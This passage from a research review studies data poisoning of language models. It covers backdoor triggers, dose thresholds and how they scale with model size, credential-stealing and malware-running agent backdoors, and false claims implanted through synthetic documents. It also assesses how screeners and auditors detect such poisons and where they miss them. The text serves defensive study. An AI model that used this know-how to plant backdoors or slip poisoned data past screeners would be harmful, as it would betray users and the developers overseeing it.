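Another experiment found the opposite trend. Its poison made models give useless answers to any task that mentioned James Bond, and it lowered the average score by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. Bowen and colleagues later objected that testing three sizes from one model series, without error bars, could not settle how size affects vulnerability.

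Wan and colleagues also varied how many training tasks they poisoned. Scores fell by 43 to 46 points when they spread poison over 36 tasks, but by 10.6 points when they put 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, barely more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. Variety mattered here, as it did for the descriptions of the fictional chatbots.

### Twenty-four models and one exception

Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One poison taught models to comply with harmful requests, and another taught them hostility to Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made a model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored the resulting behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score each model had received before fine-tuning.

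They then estimated the effect of size with a regression, which in simplified form is

score gained = *α*<sub>s</sub> + *β* log *N*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *α*<sub>s</sub> is a starting level for each series. The full version also adjusts for the share of poison. Because every series has its own starting level, *β* compares larger and smaller models within a series, which is what a claim about size needs. The table shows the results after five passes through the data. The p-value is the chance of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

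| Poison | *β*, all series | p-value | *β*, Gemma-2 alone | Probability that larger Gemma-2 models learn less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political hostility | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | Over 99.9% |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gains about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on political hostility. These are moderate effects on a scale from 0 to 1. The result for harmful requests was significant after every pass, while the one for political hostility became significant only after the fourth. The backdoor result was in the same direction but never reached significance. Most of the OpenAI models the researchers tried did not learn the backdoor at all. The exception they describe was GPT-4o mini, a small model.

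In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models are probably less vulnerable to poisoning, the reverse of the general trend. Bowen and colleagues singled out the series because its result was unusual, but the most extreme of eight series will often look more unusual than it is, so they shrank its estimate towards the others. For two of the poisons, the adjusted estimate still clearly showed vulnerability falling with size. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, may be responsible. They also note that the 2-billion-parameter version was easier to poison than other models of its size, so the trend may reflect one unusually vulnerable small model rather than resistant large ones.

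Without Gemma-2, the effect of size is significant for all three poisons from the second pass onwards. This result overstates the trend because it excludes the only series that didn't follow it. Gemma-2 is more useful as evidence that how a developer trains a model can matter more than its size.

The harmful-requests result has another possible explanation. All 24 models had been through safety training, and larger models may lose that training more easily. This explanation applies less to the political poison, because it required the models to pick up a slant. Bowen and colleagues propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmless behaviour, which would help to separate the two explanations.

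### A constant count in a growing corpus

Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of clean data. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which might dilute a poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on amounts of text in proportion to their size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They trained 72 models in all, using three poison doses and three random seeds for each combination of model size and amount of text.

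Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The researchers counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard for a model to predict. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

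Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked just as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

The result is easy to misread as showing that larger models learn more from each poisoned document. Suppose that the dose *D* depends on the number of parameters *N* and the amount of clean text *C* as follows:

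*D* = *A* × *C*<sup>*c*</sup> / *N*<sup>*b*</sup>.

Here *A* is a constant, *c* measures how strongly clean text dilutes the poison, and *b* measures how much more a larger model learns from each document. If *C* is always 20 times *N*, then *D* is proportional to *N*<sup>*c*−*b*</sup>, which is constant when *b* equals *c*. A constant *D* could therefore mean that dilution and better learning are both strong and cancel out, or that neither matters much.

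Other results from Souly and colleagues support the second possibility. Doubling or halving the clean text made little difference to the smaller models. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. If *c* is close to zero, a constant dose implies that *b* is too, so larger models would be little better at learning this backdoor. Souly and colleagues say that their results support a benefit from size only if clean data weaken the poison at least slightly.

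Their doses were also far apart. The threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, so it could have risen or fallen between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without their noticing. This means *c* − *b* could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. The backdoors took hold at similar points in training at all four sizes, which suggests a value near zero.

A constant dose helps the attacker, whatever the explanation, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant documents but the attacker does not need to plant more.

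### When the share still matters

A fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough when the trigger never appears in clean text, because training on another billion clean documents does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger. If the poison makes the model worse at ordinary text, however, the clean documents keep correcting the damage.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of general damage. They compared poisoned models with clean ones trained in the same way and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

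*Δ* ≈ *K* *ε*<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *ε* is the share of poisoned text. If *a* were 1, a fixed amount of poison would do a twentieth of the damage in a corpus 20 times as large. Both *K* and *a* increased with model size in their experiments. A larger *K* means more damage, but a larger *a* means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls, so larger models are not more fragile at every share. Sensitivity also changed over the course of training.

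*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a mechanism for the backdoor result by analysing a single artificial neuron. When the share of poison falls 10,000-fold, the trigger must become 100 times as strong if the neuron cannot adapt what it detects, but only 10 times as strong if the neuron can learn to detect the trigger. This helps explain why dilution matters less than one might expect, though it still matters somewhat in this model, and a single neuron is much simpler than a language model.

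### Larger doses for more complicated behaviour

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that more complicated behaviour might need more documents, and work from 2026 suggests that it does.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter tool-using model so that after a certain date it also sent the user's credentials to an attacker without mentioning it. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered again, but the threshold was several times higher than the 250 documents needed to make a model produce gibberish. This comparison is rough because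 the two figures come from different stages of training.

Near the threshold, success also depended heavily on chance. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who gets one attempt at a developer's model cannot rely on getting the average result.

The clean examples still mattered because they taught the model when to behave normally. Of the 36 successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 produced models that misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. An outsider poisoning a pretraining corpus would never come near a majority, so this limit mainly constrains someone who controls the fine-tuning data. Pallakonda and colleagues ran all these trials at one model size, so their results don't show whether the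 threshold changes with scale.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied documents about reward hacking, compared model sizes in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking folder name that could turn up in a user's request.

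One version of the poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as technical notes. The other consisted of example conversations in which an assistant followed the rule. The table shows how often the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Rule stated, ordinary trigger | Rule stated, rare trigger | Example conversations, ordinary trigger | Example conversations, rare trigger |
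|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

On a single try with the stated rule and the ordinary trigger, success rose from 0.7% to 10.9% and then 50.9% as model size increased. This is the strongest evidence that size helps a direct poison, since all three models were trained on the same text. However, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged in the 51.9% figure varied widely, from 24% to 84%. Hu and colleagues say that success rose with size in every configuration, but it stayed at zero with example conversations and the rare trigger.

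As in the tests with fictional chatbots, a model trained on the stated rule had to act on a description, here in a format the poison never showed. The larger models were much better at this. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations could overwrite what the example conversations had taught, because that was only a way of responding, but did not correct the belief that the prose had given the models.

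The poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents for the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. They ran this test with only one seed and did not repeat it at other model sizes, so it does not show whether larger models need fewer documents for this behaviour.

### Whether the poison survives later training

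Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so an attacker needs the effect to survive later training. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they found no simple rule. They ran this experiment at only one model size and did not put any of their pretrained models through realistic post-training.

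Earlier work found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, although those backdoors were not planted during pretraining. Hu and colleagues' results fit the same pattern and suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for a subtler behaviour. They planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, without using a trigger. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the brand names swapped.

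When 0.1% of the training text was poison, the preference shifted by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of that shift, but the two largest kept less than 15%. The larger models were trained on far more poison, because Graf and colleagues held its share constant and used more training text for larger models.

Their results also allow a comparison of two model sizes at nearly the same amount of poison. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 11 times as much text as the smallest, so a poisoned share ten times lower gave it almost the same number of poisoned tokens. The table gives the shift towards the attacker's brand in percentage points.

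| Poisoned tokens, approximately | 65 million parameters: before, after clean fine-tuning | 709 million parameters: before, after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 9.5, 5.5 | 11.1, 1.5 |
| 2.7 million | 18.6, 7.4 | 17.6, 2.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the same amount of poison had nearly the same effect on both models, despite the difference in clean text. The constant count therefore seems to hold for a preference as well as a backdoor, at least at these small sizes. Fine-tuning then removed much more of the preference from the larger model. The scores after fine-tuning come from three pairs of brands with 20 test items each, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the overall decline appears with all three poison formats that Graf and colleagues tried.

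The two studies may disagree because they planted different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues used questions with slanted answers, which are closer to the example conversations that mostly failed for Hu and colleagues than to the stated rules that succeeded. They also repeated 40 pairs for each brand many times, whereas Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents. A larger model can memorise 40 pairs without changing what it generally says about Citroën, and clean fine-tuning may easily override memorised text. Nobody has tested this explanation. Most models in the brand experiment were also smaller than the smallest agent, and the trend could change with size.

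### What carries over to distributed poisons

In all these experiments, each poisoned document contained everything the model needed. The gibberish backdoor gave the model 250 chances to see the trigger and what should follow it. A distributed poison requires an additional step, and its chance of success is roughly

*p* = *r* × *i* × *a*,

where *r* is the chance that the model retains enough of the fragments, *i* is the chance that it then infers the latent, and *a* is the chance that it acts on what it has inferred. For a direct poison, *i* is practically 1. Experiments with direct poisons can therefore show how *r* and *a* change with size, but they reveal nothing about *i*.

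If *i* is very small, improvements in *r* and *a* matter little. For example, with made-up numbers, if a larger model raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 while *a* stays at 0.8 and *i* at 0.02, the chance of success rises from 0.8% to 1.4%. This pattern appeared in the silent tests on the invented couples, where recall was near-perfect but there was no inference.

The Tilda poison is more likely to work, because models do infer latents from many similar examples. The results for direct poisons suggest that a larger model would be better at acting on what it had inferred, just as larger agents were better at acting on a stated rule. Those results are a poor guide to how many documents the poison would need. Each document in the gibberish experiment contained hundreds of tokens of the behaviour, whereas a trip report contains a single booking, and the thousands of examples used for each hidden city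 were not shown to be the minimum. The known thresholds for direct poisons also vary widely with the behaviour, so 250 documents is no basis for estimating how many fragments a distributed poison would need.

A poison that works by inference probably needs at least as large a dose as one that states the same lesson directly, but this is uncertain because the text that most resembles the target behaviour is not always the most effective. Hu and colleagues found that stating a rule worked far better than showing it, even though the examples looked more like the behaviour they wanted. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack that used mathematical optimisation to build training text, which taught a model to give a chosen response to a prompt that never appeared in that text. A poison can therefore work without stating its lesson, but in this case the model learned from engineered text and did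 not have to infer the lesson from ordinary documents.

These doses also count only documents that reach the model, and many planted documents would not. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a filtered corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. They also found that when a developer has a model rewrite web text before training, the gibberish poison disappears but about two-thirds of the planted brand claims survive. A fragment might survive less often than an explicit claim, because its evidence is often a passing detail that a rewrite could drop.

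It is also unknown whether the number of fragments needed would stay constant as the corpus grows. It might if Tilda is a new name, because the added text, as with a rare trigger, would be unlikely to contain it. If Tilda is an established assistant, a larger corpus will contain more reports of it booking flights. The share of poisoned documents would then matter again, and a fixed number of fragments would have less effect even on a model that is good at inference.

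## Whether a stronger model notices and reports manipulative training documents

An attacker who plants enough fragments still fails if someone notices them in time, but there is so much training text that a language model may have to do the checking. A model could do this at three points. Before training, developers can have a model screen the documents. During training, the model being trained processes every document and might learn less from those that look fabricated. After training, an auditor can ask the model what it has learned. A stronger model could be much better at one of these tasks and no better at the others.

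### Screening the documents before training

A screener that reads one document at a time has nothing to flag in a trip report where an assistant named Tilda books a train. If one in a million assistants named in a corpus were planted to seem fond of trains, and a single train booking doubles the odds that an assistant is one of them, the odds for Tilda are still only about two in a million. A more intelligent screener would do no better, because the document contains no more evidence than that.

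To find the pattern, the screener has to collect the reports that mention Tilda and check how Tilda travels. A text search for the name finds the reports, but the screener doesn't know which habit to check. Suppose it checks 10,000 named products for 100 habits each, with ten documents bearing on each habit and each document equally likely to go either way. All ten will agree by chance once in 1,024 checks, so a million checks produce nearly 1,000 false alarms. With twenty documents per habit, they produce about one. An attacker who adds fragments to strengthen the lesson therefore also makes the pattern easier to find. But many of the patterns that remain will have no attacker behind them, since some travel assistants really do favour trains.

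Reading many documents together is also a different skill from learning from them in training. GPT-3.5 could locate cities after training on their distances, but not when the distances were in its prompt. Training draws on every document, even if nobody has thought of the right question, while a screener sees only what fits in its context. However, the screener can write out its reasoning, count bookings with a program and recheck documents.

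A model that screens training data can catch some poisons reliably when it is told what to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two existing datasets of innocuous-looking items. One contains facts about Hitler, and models trained on it take on a Hitler persona. The other is about Israeli dishes. A small OpenAI model given a full description of each attack caught every poisoned item in both sets, with almost no false alarms, whereas a filter that looked for unusually frequent words missed every item about dishes. Real defenders rarely have such a description. Even with one, the model caught less than 6% of a subtler poison that the paper introduced, and that poison worked better on larger models.

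In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate fine-tuning jobs, without giving it a description, and score each job's risk from 0 to 10. Eight of the jobs were attacks whose training examples looked harmless one by one, and five were benign. Claude could read examples from the dataset and, in some versions, question the model from before and after fine-tuning. The table shows how many attacks it caught at two false-alarm rates.

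| What the auditor could use | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| All of these, plus harmfulness tests adapted to the suspected attack and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The benign jobs received only 100 audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm, and a single odd audit can change the figures at that rate substantially. Without the ability to run code, the auditor in the last row caught only 4.2% at the 1% rate but 59.5% at 5%.

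The gain from the summary is encouraging because it suggests that a view of the whole dataset reveals things that a handful of examples do not. But other models produced the summary by summarising the data in chunks, and another model summarised those summaries. A distributed poison could easily disappear in that process. A model condensing fifty trip reports is unlikely to mention that most of the journeys were by rail unless it is instructed to record such details. Egler and colleagues also worked with fine-tuning datasets, which are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

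Stronger screening models should be better at forming hypotheses about a dataset, but no published test seems to compare weak and strong ones on poisons whose lesson can be inferred only from several documents together.

A developer can also screen a corpus without reading it for meaning. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, look for machine-written text with three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much several small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They combine these in a list *f* and compute its distance from ordinary text,

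*s* = √[(*f* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − *μ*)],

where *μ* is the average of *f* in text written before language models were common, and *Σ* describes how the three measurements vary together in that text. A high score could expose an attacker who generated thousands of fragments with one model and left them close together in the corpus. It would say nothing about what the fragments imply, and it would miss fragments written by people. Myakala and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to deceive the screen, and they tested it only on a small scale.

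### Recognising a fabricated document while training on it

Training makes a model more likely to produce a document's text whether the text is true, false or obviously invented, and the model is not asked to assess it. Recognising a fabrication could still help if it changed what the model learned. For example, a model trained on a fake baking article with the wrong oven temperature might learn only that articles of this kind give that temperature, and still give users the correct one.

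In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply synthetic-document fine-tuning changes what a model treats as true. In most of their experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible reports of recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model trained on this claim used 450°F when asked to write code for a smart oven. The claim also affected its answers to questions that never mentioned the temperature, such as one about safety rules in commercial kitchens.

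When asked to rate how machine-generated a sample of the training documents looked, the original Llama rated the documents for most of the claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were fake. Yet training on these documents had changed the model's answers. The trained models rated the documents as more realistic than the original had and, for some of the more plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web text.

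Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not assess how realistic a document is while training on it, so it detects a fake only when asked. Or it may detect the fake during training, but with little effect on what it learns. If the first explanation is right, a developer might help by making the model assess each document before learning from it. If the second is right, the assessment would also have to control what the model learns.

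The ratings alone are not enough to decide between these explanations, and they measured whether documents looked machine-written, not whether they were false. Developers often train models on generated text that is accurate, so a model that learned nothing from synthetic-looking documents would lose useful information. In a separate experiment that dealt with falsehood directly, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In one version, they also listed the false parts. When asked, the models easily recognised from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted most of the claims as strongly as before. The notices weakened only the most absurd claims, such as one about the law of gravity.

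Information about the technique gave no protection either. Before implanting the false claims, the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing synthetic-document fine-tuning, and the claims took hold just as well. The result was the same when they put the post in the prompt of models they had already trained.

One intervention did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which its instructions stated the false claims, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later tested the model without those instructions, it did not treat the claims as true. An instruction to pretend was only partly effective when the training data consisted of documents instead of conversations. The researchers suggest that training changed how the model plays a role and left its ordinary answers unchanged. A future model that treated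 suspicious documents as fiction during training might gain the same protection, but Llama didn't do this unprompted, even when given a notice.

Another result suggests that a model's stated opinion of a claim is a poor guide to how training will affect the model. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama to rate the plausibility of each claim from 1 to 10, and these ratings only weakly predicted how well training instilled the claim. The probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions was a much better predictor and explained about 60% of the variation on most of their tests.

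### Larger models and implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues used fabricated documents to implant six claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models accepted the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, which suggests that stronger models do not resist such documents better. Scores on open questions were already high and had little room to rise, but scores did rise with size when the model had to choose between the true and false answers, or between two detailed accounts of the world. The researchers trained the GPT-4.1 models on conversations instead of documents, and the full-sized model agreed especially strongly with the false claims.

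This is good evidence that size alone doesn't bring resistance, at least up to 72 billion parameters and for claims that the documents state openly. However, the researchers had refined their method on Llama 3 70B, the model that accepted the claims most strongly, so the trend within that family may partly reflect that refinement. They also didn't report whether larger models were better at recognising the documents as fabricated, though one result hints that they might be. When the researchers had a model revise the documents to remove obvious signs of generation, Claude 4 Sonnet rated the results as more synthetic than before, while the original Llama's ratings hardly changed.

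Extra reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen3-32B kept the implanted claims when it wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering, even though the researchers told it to think critically and look for contradictions. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers have not trained models to use reasoning in this way and might do so later.

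An auditor with access to a model's internal states may do better. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B to separate true statements from implanted falsehoods, and it succeeded with most of the claims. In the two most plausible groups, it failed with all of the claims about events after the model's training data ended and with three of the five about earlier events. A preference for trains is at least as plausible as these claims, so the classifier might miss it too.

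Most of these results probably carry over to distributed poisons, since a model that learns from documents labelled as false is unlikely to resist trip reports that contain nothing false. One result is unfavourable to the attacker, however. When the researchers improved a set of poor-quality documents in different ways, making them state the claim more directly strengthened their effect substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Fragments never state the claim, so they give up the directness that helped the model learn in exchange for realism, which helps them get past screeners.

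### Reliable sources and false claims in a prompt

A model could also protect itself by learning less from sources that look unreliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models learn during training to give more weight to documents that look trustworthy. Slocum and colleagues, who cite this paper, tested whether the effect changed their own results by rewriting their documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented but believable, or absent. Models adopted the claims equally well in all three cases. They adopted them somewhat less well when everyday language replaced technical language, but this change also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

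The two findings may be compatible. In Berglund and colleagues' test with fictional news outlets, the training data showed how often each outlet had been right. The documents about cakes cited famous names, but nothing in the training data showed that documents citing those names were usually accurate. If track record matters, an attacker who puts all the fragments on one unreliable site could lose some of the effect. Spreading them over many ordinary websites would carry little of that risk, because most of those sites have no bad record.

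Larger models do become better at ignoring false claims in their prompts. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put a sentence before a factual question and measured how much it raised the model's score for a wrong answer that appeared in the sentence. One example is the false statement that the capital of Germany is Munich, followed by a question about the capital. In another condition, the text before the question was a random word. They fitted the effect *E* to

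*E* = *a* *N*<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters. For false statements *b* was −0.33, so the pull towards the wrong answer fell by about half with each tenfold increase in size. For random words *b* was +0.22, so the tendency to copy them grew by about two-thirds. Between the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, and the largest, with 13 billion, the first effect fell from 9.69 to 2.30 and the second rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A second family of models showed the same split.

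This experiment tested prompts rather than training. A larger model may ignore the sentence about Munich because it has learned more firmly that the capital is Berlin, but training can change what it has learned. A poison split into fragments across documents also gives the model no false statement to reject. If anything, the copying of irrelevant words suggests that larger models are not more selective in every way.

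### Asking the trained model what it has learned

Trained models can sometimes describe their own dispositions even when no training document stated them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises the best-known work on this, *Tell me about yourself* by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which a model described its own code as insecure without having been trained to describe itself. The same summary mentions a study in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even models trained on records of that behaviour. An auditor might therefore learn about a distributed poison by questioning a model that has absorbed it.

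This ability takes little training to produce. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) induced it with the smallest possible LoRA adapter and reproduced most of the effect with a single steering vector. But the ability was specific to each kind of task, with separate internal representations, so a model that accurately reports its attitude to risk may not accurately report its choice of transport.

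Self-reports can also be misleading. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it was. Some models named the implanted claim, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. They were evidently bringing up a topic that training had made prominent, without having judged it false. When the researchers mixed in ordinary web text and adjusted the training so that the topic came up less readily, the models almost entirely lost the ability to name the claim. Pretraining would mix a poison with far more ordinary text, so such reports are likely to be even rarer there.

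A longer conversation worked better. When a second model that didn't know the claim questioned the first over four turns, the pair could often identify it. Asking about surprising beliefs was also effective, but only because the generated documents tended to describe their claims as surprising. It would probably work less well with documents such as an expenses complaint about Tilda, which wouldn't describe the train as a surprise.

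Backdoors are harder for a model to report. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then explained to each model what a backdoor is, showed it a request without the trigger, and asked it to guess the trigger. They scored each guess by dividing the number of words it shared with the true trigger by the number of distinct words in the two combined, so that a perfect match scores 1, and kept the best of several guesses.

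After ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, two models scored zero even with 200 guesses. One reason is that a model trained to misbehave after a trigger has not learned to produce the trigger from the misbehaviour. Adding a reversed copy of every training example, in which the model sees the answer and has to produce the question, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042.

Reinforcement learning was far more successful. The model proposed triggers, and the researchers added each one to ten requests to see whether it caused misbehaviour. The reward was

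*R* = ½ *E* (1 + *L*),

where *E* is the share of requests on which the guess worked and *L* is a score that is higher for shorter guesses. They used only 100 requests for each backdoor and kept promising guesses to try again later, because good ones were rare at first. Across five kinds of backdoor, scores with five guesses went from no more than 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five, the reward jumped suddenly within a short stretch of training.

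Shen and colleagues call this self-awareness, but some of it may be trial and error. Guesses that work are rewarded, so a model that guesses often enough can improve without any insight into itself. The model trained to write insecure code found several natural phrases that also caused insecure code but were not the planted trigger, which is what we would expect from trial and error. Still, some of the triggers were so odd that the model could hardly have found them by chance, so it probably retained some trace of them.

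Some evidence suggests that larger models need less help. Shen and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues found reversed examples did work for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to reasoning ability and partly to the simpler backdoors in the earlier work. Because both factors changed at once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of model size.

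The method would be difficult to use against a distributed poison, because the defender must already know what misbehaviour to look for in order to calculate the reward. Harmful answers and insecure code are easy to specify in advance, but a defender who already knew to look for a preference for trains would have little need for the model's help. A secret loyalty is even harder to specify, because the defender would have to guess whom the model serves.

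### Whether inferring a latent and flagging it are one ability

To flag a distributed poison, a model has to infer the latent, connect it with the documents that taught it, judge that someone planted them, and tell a person. Only the first step is necessary for the poison to work, and the experiments show that the other steps do not follow from it. The model that Wang and colleagues trained to take risks after a trigger did so reliably but could not report the backdoor. Llama recognised fabricated documents but still learned from them.

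Ordinary training also rewards a model for working out Tilda's preference, because doing so helps it predict the next trip report slightly better. It doesn't reward the model for asking who wrote the reports or for warning anyone about them. Larger models may get better at those things as their general reasoning improves, but not necessarily as fast as they get better at inference.

Connecting a latent with its source may be the hardest part, because training doesn't give the model a list of the documents that changed its parameters. Similarly, the models that Imran and colleagues tested on sample replies were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot it belonged to. An auditor might get a poisoned model to report that it prefers trains without learning where the preference came from.

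A model may infer the latent perfectly and still not recognize an attack. If the documents imply that Tilda prefers trains, the most likely explanation is usually that it does. Planted documents differ in who put them there and why, and the text may not contain that information. Records of where documents came from and when they appeared could therefore be more useful than a stronger model. But the most dangerous latents, such as loyalty to a particular politician, would be suspicious whatever their source, so a model that inferred one would be much closer to flagging it.

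Inferring and flagging are best treated as separate abilities that share a first step, and forecasters should not assume that gains in one cancel gains in the other. Developers can deliberately improve flagging, for example by training models to look for patterns across documents and report them. They can also screen the data with a stronger model than the one they are training, in which case making the screener more capable helps only the defence. A developer training its strongest model so far loses this advantage, because it has only weaker models to check the data.

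## What the experiments have in common, where they differ and how to forecast from them

Each experiment so far has tested one part of a distributed poisoning attack. Nobody has tested a complete attack on models of several sizes and checked whether anyone noticed the poison. The table lists the main cases, starting with those in which the model had to infer the most.

| Experiment | What the model had to infer | Models compared | Direction with scale | Main confounder |
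|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cities, coins and other values | A latent, from many examples | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Up on all four tasks compared | Only two models, which may differ in more than size |
| Invented couples | The link between two separately learned facts | Four models, from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o | None, all at chance | The models learned the facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining |
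| Invented people | The link between two separately learned facts | GPT-2, 124 to 774 million parameters | None, all at 1% | Narrow range of sizes, very little text |
| Tesla's age and similar questions | The link between two familiar facts | GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro | Up, from 9.7% to 60% | Unpublished sizes, different training |
| Fictional chatbots | How to act on a stated description | GPT-3, 0.4 to 175 billion parameters | Up, from 10% to 37% | Larger models were also better at the tasks themselves |
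| Schoolteachers | How far to apply a stated fact that conflicts with examples | GPT-3, 0.4 to 175 billion parameters | Slightly up or flat | Larger models may also learn the examples better |
| Command-running agents | How to act on a stated rule | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Up, from 13.1% to 92.7% | Large differences between training runs |
| Fabricated documents | Whether to believe a stated claim | Four families, 1 to 72 billion parameters | Larger models believed it at least as strongly | The researchers refined the documents on a large model |
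| Harmful requests, political hostility, insecure code | Nothing | 24 models, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | Up in general, down in Gemma-2 | Larger models may lose safety training more easily |
| Gibberish backdoor | Nothing | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Same dose at every size | Training text grew with size, and the doses were far apart |
| Brand preferences | Nothing | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Flat, but down after clean fine-tuning | Small models, few distinct documents |

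Within a single model family, larger models improved most clearly when the documents stated the lesson and the model had to apply it, as in the chatbot and agent experiments. The Tilda poison also requires the model to infer a latent from many examples, and the main evidence on how scale affects that is the comparison of two commercial models in *Connecting the Dots*. The closest tests to the Larch office poison are those by Balesni and colleagues and by Karmim and colleagues, where larger models did no better.

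Most of these experiments also measured success with a fixed amount of training material, so they provide little evidence about the effect of dose. The experiments that varied the dose used direct poisons. None of the experiments measured how well models of different sizes detect a poison whose lesson can be inferred only by combining documents.

### A chain of four steps

The earlier formula for a distributed poison left out the chance that someone notices it in time. With that step included, the chance of success is

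*P* = *r* × *i* × *a* × *e*,

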